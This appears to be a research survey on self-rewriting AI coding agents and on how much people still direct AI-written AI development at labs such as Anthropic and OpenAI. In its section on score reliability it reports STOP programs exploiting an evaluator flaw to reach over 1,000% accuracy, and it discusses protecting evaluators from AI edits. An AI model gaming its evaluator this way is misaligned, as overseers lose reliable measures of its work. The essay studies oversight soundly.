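SICA always works from its best version, so it can get stuck at a local maximum. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead keeps an archive of all working versions. The system uses benchmark tests in place of the Gödel machine's proofs, and its branching lines of descent are modeled on evolution.

The seed program was deliberately simple. It gave the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration had four steps.

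1. The machine picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. The best agents go on to a total of 200 tasks.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has. Suppose that chance were proportional to a weight, equal to the agent's score divided by one more than its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children would have a weight of 0.1. One that solves 30% and has none would have a weight of 0.3, so it would be three times as likely to be chosen as the next parent despite its lower score.

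After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The new agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

The branching archive proved useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but had descendants that beat every earlier agent.

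Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the machine, each with one part disabled. The first kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder. In the second, the seed agent made every modification and its descendants only solved tasks. The second version's scores rose early and then levelled off well below the full machine's. This is the best evidence in these experiments that replacing the code that does the rewriting helps, because the second version and the full machine used the same base model and differed mainly in which agent did the editing.

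The evolved code also improved results with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the machine had not used, the seed solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%, so how much the new code helped still depended on the model.

The machine could not change its base model, its benchmarks, or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Those rules give every agent in the archive some chance of selection, so the seed can always be chosen as a parent, even if the best agent no longer contains any of the seed's lines. Zhang and colleagues left changing the rules and retraining the model to future work.

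### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that is good at solving tasks may still be bad at rewriting itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at the Saudi university KAUST built in 2025, therefore judges a potential parent by the results of its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If the family has solved *s* tasks and failed *f*, the machine draws a random number from the distribution

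Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f)),

where κ sets how much the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Agents with few results get widely varying draws, so they still have a chance.

Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 and its descendants 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, but A and its descendants together have solved 22 of 60, compared with 37 of 60 for B and its descendants. With κ at 1, the machine nearly always selects B.

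*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this family measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, which also evaluates a rewrite by everything it leads to. A real program can only estimate the measure from the few descendants it has tested.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed the evidence the parent gets. In the earlier machines, an agent usually rewrites itself after looking at one failed task. The Mendel machine can also show the agent a second task it attempted, or how an agent from another branch handled the same task.

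A second failure can narrow down the cause. Suppose a task requires ten abilities and the agent lacks one of them. After one failure, any of the ten could be the missing one. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two required abilities with the first, the missing ability must be one of those two.

Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel machines from the same seed with the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and allowed each 24 rewrites and 200 task attempts. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the seed solved 68.3%, the best Huxley agent 73.3% and the best Mendel agent 78.3%, a lead of only three tasks over the Huxley agent. The runs took about four days each on eight high-end GPUs. The lead was much larger on Polyglot, where the Mendel agent solved 93.2%, the Huxley agent 77.9% and the seed 50.8%.

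When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between branches, the Polyglot score dropped to 74.6%. When they removed the comparison between tasks, it was 79.7%. They acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs, so luck may account for some of these differences.

The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on SWE-bench Pro without further changes. The seed solved 16.7% of the tasks, the Mendel agent 26.7%, and the Huxley agent 13.3%. A program can therefore improve greatly on the benchmark it evolved on while getting slightly worse at closely related work.

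### Scoring edits before they run

Testing new agents uses most of the resources in these searches. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to predict which edits are worth testing. Their seed is a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more. The search first tests 96 edits and uses the results to fit a simple formula that predicts an agent's success rate from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit. In each of the next 24 steps, the search generates eight edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted success rate.

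The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results (rank correlation 0.18 to 0.34), but they still helped somewhat. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 81.2% with the seed to 87.0% when the search used the predictions, compared with 85.1% when it chose parents by the Huxley method. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so there may be no difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the methods were nearly tied, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

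The study's aims are modest, but its testing is unusually careful. Darzi and colleagues made 12 runs for each combination of model and benchmark, gave every method the same amount of testing, and reported scores on problems not used in the selection. The total gains over the seed were 4 to 8 points, far smaller than the 30 or more points reported for SICA and the Darwin machine. The stricter testing may explain only part of this gap, because the models and benchmarks also differ.

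Their results also show how much a program can gain while staying close to its seed. The best agent from the 96 initial edits was at most two edits away from the seed and already had 28% to 65% of the final gain, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Changing the model as well

All of these programs left their base models unchanged. In *DARWIN* (Jiang, 2026), a project separate from the Darwin Gödel Machine, GPT-4o-mini instead edited the training code for ten small language models that learn to write like Shakespeare, but not the evaluation scripts. The best four went on to the next generation.

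The best model came from the fourth of five generations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 37.7, down 2% from the starting value of 38.5. The fifth generation's perplexity was slightly higher than the starting value. More than a third of the training runs hit errors. Jiang concludes that there was no significant improvement. The small models also never edited any code, so even a large gain would not have made GPT-4o-mini better at the next round.

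The system in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) worked on a much larger scale. Over four rounds, it adjusted the post-training (the training after pre-training) of a 30-billion-parameter model. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public competition's leaderboard, against a top score of 0.87, and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries.

A single trial took weeks of computing. To keep results comparable, the designers chose to start every round from the same training code, which people had checked. AI workers changed only copies of this code, so the original could not be gradually replaced, however many rounds the system ran. The system still achieved a nearly top score.

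*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a loop that changes both the scaffold and the model. The loop would build many scaffolds for a model, train the model on records of their successes and failures, and then rebuild the scaffolds to suit the new model. Fan and Huang tried 65 scaffolds, and the best one solved 4% more tasks than a standard scaffold. They also report 438 records for training the model, but they don't report retraining it.

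In a smaller system, the model that edited the scaffold was itself trained. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, handled simulated conversations with retail and airline customers and edited the scaffold before training updated its weights. Each of the two rounds took about 84 hours on four GPUs and cost $260 to $360.

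The success rate rose by 11.8 points in retail (95% interval 6.1 to 17.5) and by 8.0 points for the airline (0.5 to 16.0). At the start, three much larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were clearly better in all twelve comparisons. After two rounds, none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the larger models used the original scaffold and a low reasoning setting, so a better scaffold might have improved their results too.

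Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue, but this is the clearest case here of a system that changes both parts and gets better. It began from weights that Google had already trained, and fine-tuning usually preserves most of what a model has learned, so a system can change its weights without replacing what they contain.

### Which parts stay fixed

| System | Rewritten | Not rewritten |
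|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that asks for improvements and picks the best | Base model, scoring function |
| SICA | The agent's whole codebase | Base models, scoring formula, rule for choosing the next editor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's whole codebase | Base model, benchmarks, archive and parent selection |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | Base model, benchmarks, selection by descendants |
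| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | Base model, benchmarks, rules for choosing parents and evidence |
| Edit scoring (Darzi and colleagues) | Prompt and problem-solving loop | Base models, tests, search procedure |
| DARWIN | Training code of small models | The model that writes the edits, evaluation scripts, central controller |
| *A-Evolve-Training* | Copies of the training code, and through them the model's weights | The original training code, the competition's scoring |
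| *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* | Scaffold and model weights | The training settings, which were the same in both rounds |

Most systems change the scaffold and keep the base model, the evaluator and the outer loop that selects what to modify next. Surveys also separate changes to the scaffold from changes to the model. For example, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists SICA and the Darwin machine under changes to agent code, and Absolute Zero, which sets its own tasks, under changes to the model.

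But each of the three usually fixed parts has exceptions. The last two systems in the table change a model's weights. For the outer loop, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names the Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. Robeyns and colleagues, however, point out that the Gödel Agent's tools let it change only small parts of itself.

The exceptions are weakest for the evaluator. SICA wrote two of the four benchmarks in its main experiment, but people prompted it to do so and wrote the formula that combined the results. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) appears from its title to describe rewriting without an evaluator, but human-written tests still measure how good its agents are. EURISKO could change its own heuristics but depended heavily on its user. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber as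 observing that the user judged its output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Most of these parts stayed the same because researchers chose not to let the programs change them. Zhang and colleagues left the base model alone because training one is expensive. Jiang protected the evaluation scripts so that the AI couldn't make the test easier. These results therefore don't show that a program can't replace such parts. They are also weak evidence that an objective survives because a program has reason to keep it, since these programs mostly had no way to remove theirs.

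### How far the scores can be trusted

Some agents raised their scores without getting better at the task. In one STOP experiment, rewritten programs exploited a flaw in how the evaluator counted correct answers and scored over 1,000% accuracy. That error is easy to notice, but an exploit that raised a score from 40% to 50% would look like ordinary progress. Separate tests help detect such exploits. The Darwin machine's best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against the seed's 14.2%, which suggests that it had improved at coding.

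Zhang and colleagues thought that the SWE-bench Verified tasks were probably in their base models' training data, and OpenAI confirmed this for frontier models in a February 2026 audit. A model may therefore partly remember the solutions. A better scaffold might help it recall them, and the score would not distinguish this from better programming. The audit also found that many of the tests it checked reject correct solutions.

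The benchmark also becomes much narrower when researchers use only part of it. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, the 50-task subset from the Darwin experiment has 25 tasks from Django and 25 from Sphinx, two Python projects. An agent could do well on it by learning habits that suit these two projects.

The scores of different systems are not comparable. SICA's 53% comes from 50 randomly chosen tasks with a five-minute limit, and the Darwin machine's 50% comes from a different selection of tasks. The Huxley machine's reported 56.7% comes from 60 tasks with another base model.

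Before any rewriting, the Mendel experiment's seed solved 68.3%, more than the best Darwin agent solved after 80 iterations. The newer base model is probably the main reason, although the seeds may differ too. If the model is the main reason, the change of model between 2025 and 2026, which no self-rewriting program made, raised the score more than two weeks of rewriting did.

### Text share and seed dependence are unmeasured

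Nobody appears to have published how much of the seed's code survives in the best of these agents. For the Darwin machine, one could calculate the share of the text that survives by comparing the first and last versions line by line, because Zhang and colleagues list all the modifications that led to their best agents.

A good deal of the seed program's code probably survives, partly because these runs are short. The Mendel machine made 24 rewrites per run. If each had built on the one before and replaced a random tenth of the lines, about 8% of the seed's lines would have been left. More should remain in practice, because new agents branch off in different directions and the best agent is therefore fewer than 24 rewrites away from the seed.

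Many of the rewrites also add features instead of replacing code, so the original program's share of the text could fall mainly because the program grew, even if most of the original lines remain.

Apparently no one has published a comparison of runs from deliberately different seeds, so the effect of the seed is also unmeasured. Liu and colleagues used the same seed when they compared the Huxley and Mendel machines, which is right for comparing two methods but cannot show how much the seed matters. Their computer simulation varied how good the first program was, but it assumed that there is one ideal program and measured the distance to it, so it could not show whether different seeds lead to different kinds of program.

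A few observations suggest that the starting point matters. Zelikman and colleagues tried several prompts for their seed and chose the one that seemed to get the most original proposals from GPT-4. Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's first ideas often shaped its later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as storing open files in a cache, tended to produce variations on it. This could widen differences between seeds, but it could also make two runs from the same seed diverge.

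Any measurement of seed dependence has to separate the effect of the seed from chance variation between runs. In the 12-run experiments by Darzi and colleagues, the final scores from a single seed had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points. A 4-point gap between two runs from different seeds is therefore no evidence that the seed made a difference.

### A run that would be decisive

A decisive experiment would use several seed programs and let them rewrite every part of themselves. Four teams could each write a working seed without seeing the others' code, and researchers could start 12 runs from each. All 48 runs would have the same initial base model, data and computing budget. The programs could edit their scaffolds, evaluators and outer loops, and retrain their base models. Researchers would keep the original evaluator and a large set of hidden tasks on a separate computer that the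 programs could not reach, and use them only to measure the results.

Recording where each line came from would show what share of the text in each generation comes from the original program. The runs would have to be longer than those so far, because even if each rewrite replaced a random tenth of the lines, that share would take 44 successive rewrites to fall below 1%. At SICA's cost per round, 44 rounds in each of the 48 runs would total about $1 million, not counting any retraining of models.

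To measure how much the final programs depend on their seeds, researchers should compare which hidden tasks the programs solve, not just how many. Two programs that each solve 70% of the tasks would both succeed or both fail on 58% of them if their successes were unrelated, and on all of them if they solved the same tasks. If results matched as often between programs from different seeds as between programs from the same seed, the choice among these four seeds would no longer matter.

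In some of the runs, only the seed should edit code, as in the Darwin experiment. If the other runs kept improving on the hidden tasks after the seed-only runs levelled off, their programs would have replaced the seed's method of rewriting with a better one. Researchers could then run the test for a changed objective on the late programs to find out which objective still determines what they do.

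A cheaper version that keeps the base model fixed would still answer these questions for the scaffold, but it would not show what happens when a program also replaces the model that writes its code.

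## How much people still contribute where AI writes AI

AI companies are the largest case of software helping to write its successors. Their language models now write most of the companies' new code, including code for training and testing later models. No company has a single seed program, so the closest equivalent is the code its engineers wrote before models began writing most of it. At Anthropic, this is roughly the code from before February 2025, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of the company's new code.

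The companies publish many figures about this change, but hardly any of them is one of the four measures.

### What the shares of AI-written code count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company could attribute to Claude over 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. People typed less than 20%, because the remaining lines include some of Claude's that the attribution missed and files that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also counted scripts and experimental code.

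Definitions like these also matter for an older dispute. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Articles later that year claimed that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed it. More than a year after the prediction, Claude's reported share by the stricter count of merged lines was still only "more than 80%".

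The newest figure, from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus, is that Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't state how much of Claude's code reaches production without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges that no outsider has verified several of its operating figures, and the 90% comes from its internal records.

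Google says AI generates 75% of its new code. In 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the share was more than a quarter and that engineers reviewed and accepted the code.

All these figures measure new code, whereas text share measures all the code in use. Suppose a company has 10 million lines that people wrote, and reports that AI writes 90% of its new code. If it adds 40 million lines and deletes nothing, the old code is still 20% of the total. If it instead adds 10 million lines that replace all the old ones, the old code's text share is zero.

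The figures don't show that engineers type less than before. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the multiple was exactly 45 and Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the other 10% would be 4.5 times everything the average engineer contributed per day in 2024. At that multiple, Claude's share would have to be above 97.8% for the rest to fall below the 2024 level. Claude's share is reported only as "more than 90%" and may well be that high, and some of the remaining code is generated automatically rather than typed.

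In the second quarter the multiple was only 8. That figure measures code merged by the typical engineer, while the later one measures code contributed by the average engineer, so a few people running very large numbers of agents could account for part of the jump. Anthropic itself said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

### Coding tools that write their own code

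A company's codebase contains many programs. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are closer to a single program that rewrites itself, because their developers use each tool to work on its own code.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that the program had written all of his contributions to its own code over the previous thirty days, about 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. At that rate of removal, the original human-written share of the text could fall quickly, although many of the removed lines may have been written by Claude a few weeks earlier. Another Anthropic employee, quoted anonymously in Anthropic's article, had not written any code for about five months.

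OpenAI similarly reported in February 2026 that its Codex team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Here the AI helped produce its own weights as well as the scaffold around them.

In both cases, people still decided what to change. Cherny chose the features, and a human team decided what the early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex should work on. So a tool can write all its own code while people choose every improvement.

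A more complete replacement took place in July 2026, when AI rewrote Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code is built on it. The rewrite covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. Almost none of the new version's text comes from the Zig code.

The old program still determined what the new one had to do. Bun's tests are mostly written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they can run on either version and check whether both behave the same way. If the original Bun had handled a file format differently, a faithful port would have copied the difference. The original program therefore matters a great deal when measured by seed dependence, and the people who decided how Bun should behave matter a great deal when measured by objective retention.

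Information share is harder to estimate. A port can reuse the old program's algorithms and structure, which keeps the share high. But Rust requires code to show which part of the program owns each piece of memory, while Zig leaves the programmer to keep track of this. Some of the ownership information in the Rust version was therefore only implicit in the Zig version, and some may be new.

A port is also easier to check than most rewrites, because a working program already exists. The port is good evidence that AI can replace half a million lines of human-written code in less than two weeks, but much weaker evidence about programs that do something new, for which nobody has written tests.

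### Who directs the research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since the definition allows for human direction.

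Anthropic's own index, published that month, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" still means working under human supervision. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If a model tends to rate work as AI-led whenever the AI did most of the typing, the index will be too high. The increase since February is probably more reliable than the August figure, provided the same model rated both months by the same rules.

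The index doesn't correspond to any of the four measures. For example, Claude could lead a project that leaves the old code in place, and an engineer could direct every step of one that replaces it all. The index is most relevant to objective retention, because a person who no longer chooses the experiments has fewer chances to notice if the experiments serve the wrong goal.

Researchers in China propose a broader scale in the September 2026 preprint about "the last AI built by humans". Live Science reports that it sorts AI systems into five levels by their ability to improve themselves. People still lead most of the development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. The researchers are motivated partly by the hope that self-improvement could reduce the rising cost of building advanced models.

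According to The Indian Express, METR's reviewers found that human researchers still control development at Anthropic and that AI speeds up the work mainly as an assistant, though they saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Even with Claude writing over 90% of the code, this is closer to the bottom of the scale than the top, by the preprint's description.

### Research with and without a score

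How much AI can do alone depends heavily on whether people have supplied a score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a gap that a method closes:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

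Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents' methods may have suited the test better than the problem.

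In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried harder questions with no such score. They took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly.

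Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. Still, these researchers knew the questions better than almost anyone. The engineering was complete, but the judgment about what would count as a good answer was missing. In the Anthropic project, people had supplied that judgment in advance.

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, chose between the model's suggestion and the human's decision. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and that of the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

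These moments were chosen because the researcher had made a poor decision. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of comparisons. If weak and strong decisions were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of comparisons, so removing the researchers would make more decisions worse than better. A system that referred decisions to a person only when the model was likely to be wrong would do better than either the model or the researchers alone, but it would need a way to identify those cases.

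### How much of a doubled pace is due to AI

Another approach is to estimate how much slower progress would be without AI. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

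METR's later estimate that the pace had roughly doubled depends a good deal on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. thezvi explains that including more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence its reviewers could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

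On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. A document dated the day before states that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic has moved from denying a doubling to expecting one, but it hasn't reported a sustained doubling from its released models.

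Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, or 60% of what it is now.

Taking away the AI would reduce Anthropic's current pace by 40%, but taking away the people might eliminate nearly all of it, because nobody would be choosing the problems or deciding which results to trust. The two losses don't have to total 100%, because people and AI depend on each other, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that people contribute the other 60%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

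Employees report much larger gains for their own work. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the company might move only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the other 45% not at all, the total time falls by half, and the part that AI hasn't sped up takes 91% of the remaining time. Human work can thus become a small part of the output while still taking up most of the time.

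### What people still supply

| Input | What people do | What AI already does | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Choose problems and decide which results to trust | Proposes and runs experiments | Objective retention |
| Review | Approve, correct and reject changes | Checks changes for bugs before people merge them | Text share and objective retention |
| Training data | Wrote most of the text that the first models learned from | Generates and processes data | Human information from outside the seed |
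| Evaluators | Set the goals and scoring rules | Runs tests and grades work | Objective retention |
| Hardware and money | Build data centers and pay for them | Helps its developers sell it | None of the four measures |

Code review may be the first of these human contributions to become a formality. If the 45-fold average applied, an engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500. Reading them at 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, would take over 11 hours a day. Anthropic already describes human review as a bottleneck.

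The company therefore has Claude review proposed changes as well. It estimates that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the two kinds of review catch different mistakes, but the estimate doesn't show that either kind is enough on its own.

Training data is harder to divide between people and AI. When Claude generates practice problems and a computer checks the answers, people may have written none of the resulting text, but Claude itself learned largely from human writing. Counting only who wrote the latest text would therefore understate people's contribution, just as counting the lines in Thompson's compiler would miss the number he typed.

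AI is also doing more of the evaluation. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude decides whether a coding session succeeded, another compares the models' research decisions with people's, and Anthropic's models made the ratings behind the 26% figure. These are some of the main records of how much Claude can do without people. If Claude's judgment is consistently biased, the same bias could affect all three.

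Anthropic's staffing and spending suggest that human effort hasn't shrunk in absolute terms. The company had 5,300 employees in September 2026, more than five times as many as at the end of 2024. Since April, its monthly internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has been worth more than it pays its staff, excluding shares. Running Claude may cost the company far less than those prices, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, which people have to finance whether people or AI write the code.

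People also retain legal control. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. This control does not depend on how much code people write, but it helps keep the human objective in force only if the people in charge can tell what the models are doing.

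Some human input may remain because companies choose to keep it. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't expect it will be safe to let Claude build successive models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in charge. But competition works against this. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", Anthropic's name for having each Claude help build the next, as the company's core business plan, which it says it needs to keep up with its rivals.

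*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much of an AI's improvement feeds back into faster research. In this model, the feedback loop can be almost closed while people still contribute a lot, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A few people who approve good ideas quickly could therefore keep the feedback at nearly full strength, and the objective people chose would still apply.

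### Records that would show human input becoming negligible

To measure text share, a company would need to publish the origin of every line now in use, instead of the share of new lines written by AI. The record should cover training code and tests as well as products, and show which lines date from before AI took over. Version-control software already stores most of this information, but a port like Bun's makes every line look new, so the record should also mark code that AI translated from an earlier human-written version.

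Company data are least useful for measuring seed dependence, because no company has built the same model twice from different codebases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI started with separate code, and their best models can do many of the same things. This suggests that the original code isn't decisive, but the similarity could also come from published research, similar data and people who have worked for more than one of the companies. A better test would be to run the proposed experiment, with independently written seeds, on codebases that train small models.

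The most useful record of people's contribution would be a log of every time someone rejected an AI's decision and what happened afterwards. A count of rejections isn't enough, because people who overrule only one decision in a thousand still contribute a great deal if that decision would have erased the training data.

Companies could also take people out of a random selection of projects and compare the results with those of normally supervised projects. Outsiders would judge both without knowing which was which. If supervised projects succeed 60% of the time and unsupervised ones 50%, about 390 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Equal success rates would mean that human direction had stopped adding much on projects of that kind. The projects should run for weeks or months, because an AI can follow an earlier human decision for a long time before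 it needs a new one.

The models' ratings need a similar check. People could rate a random sample of 400 pieces of the work behind Anthropic's 26% figure, without seeing Claude's ratings. Their ratings would give an estimate of the share Claude led, accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

Lastly, a company would have to record who wrote each evaluator and who approved changes to it. If AI systems had written all the evaluators in use, the company could edit the stated goals to see whether the human objective still had any effect. No company has published such records.
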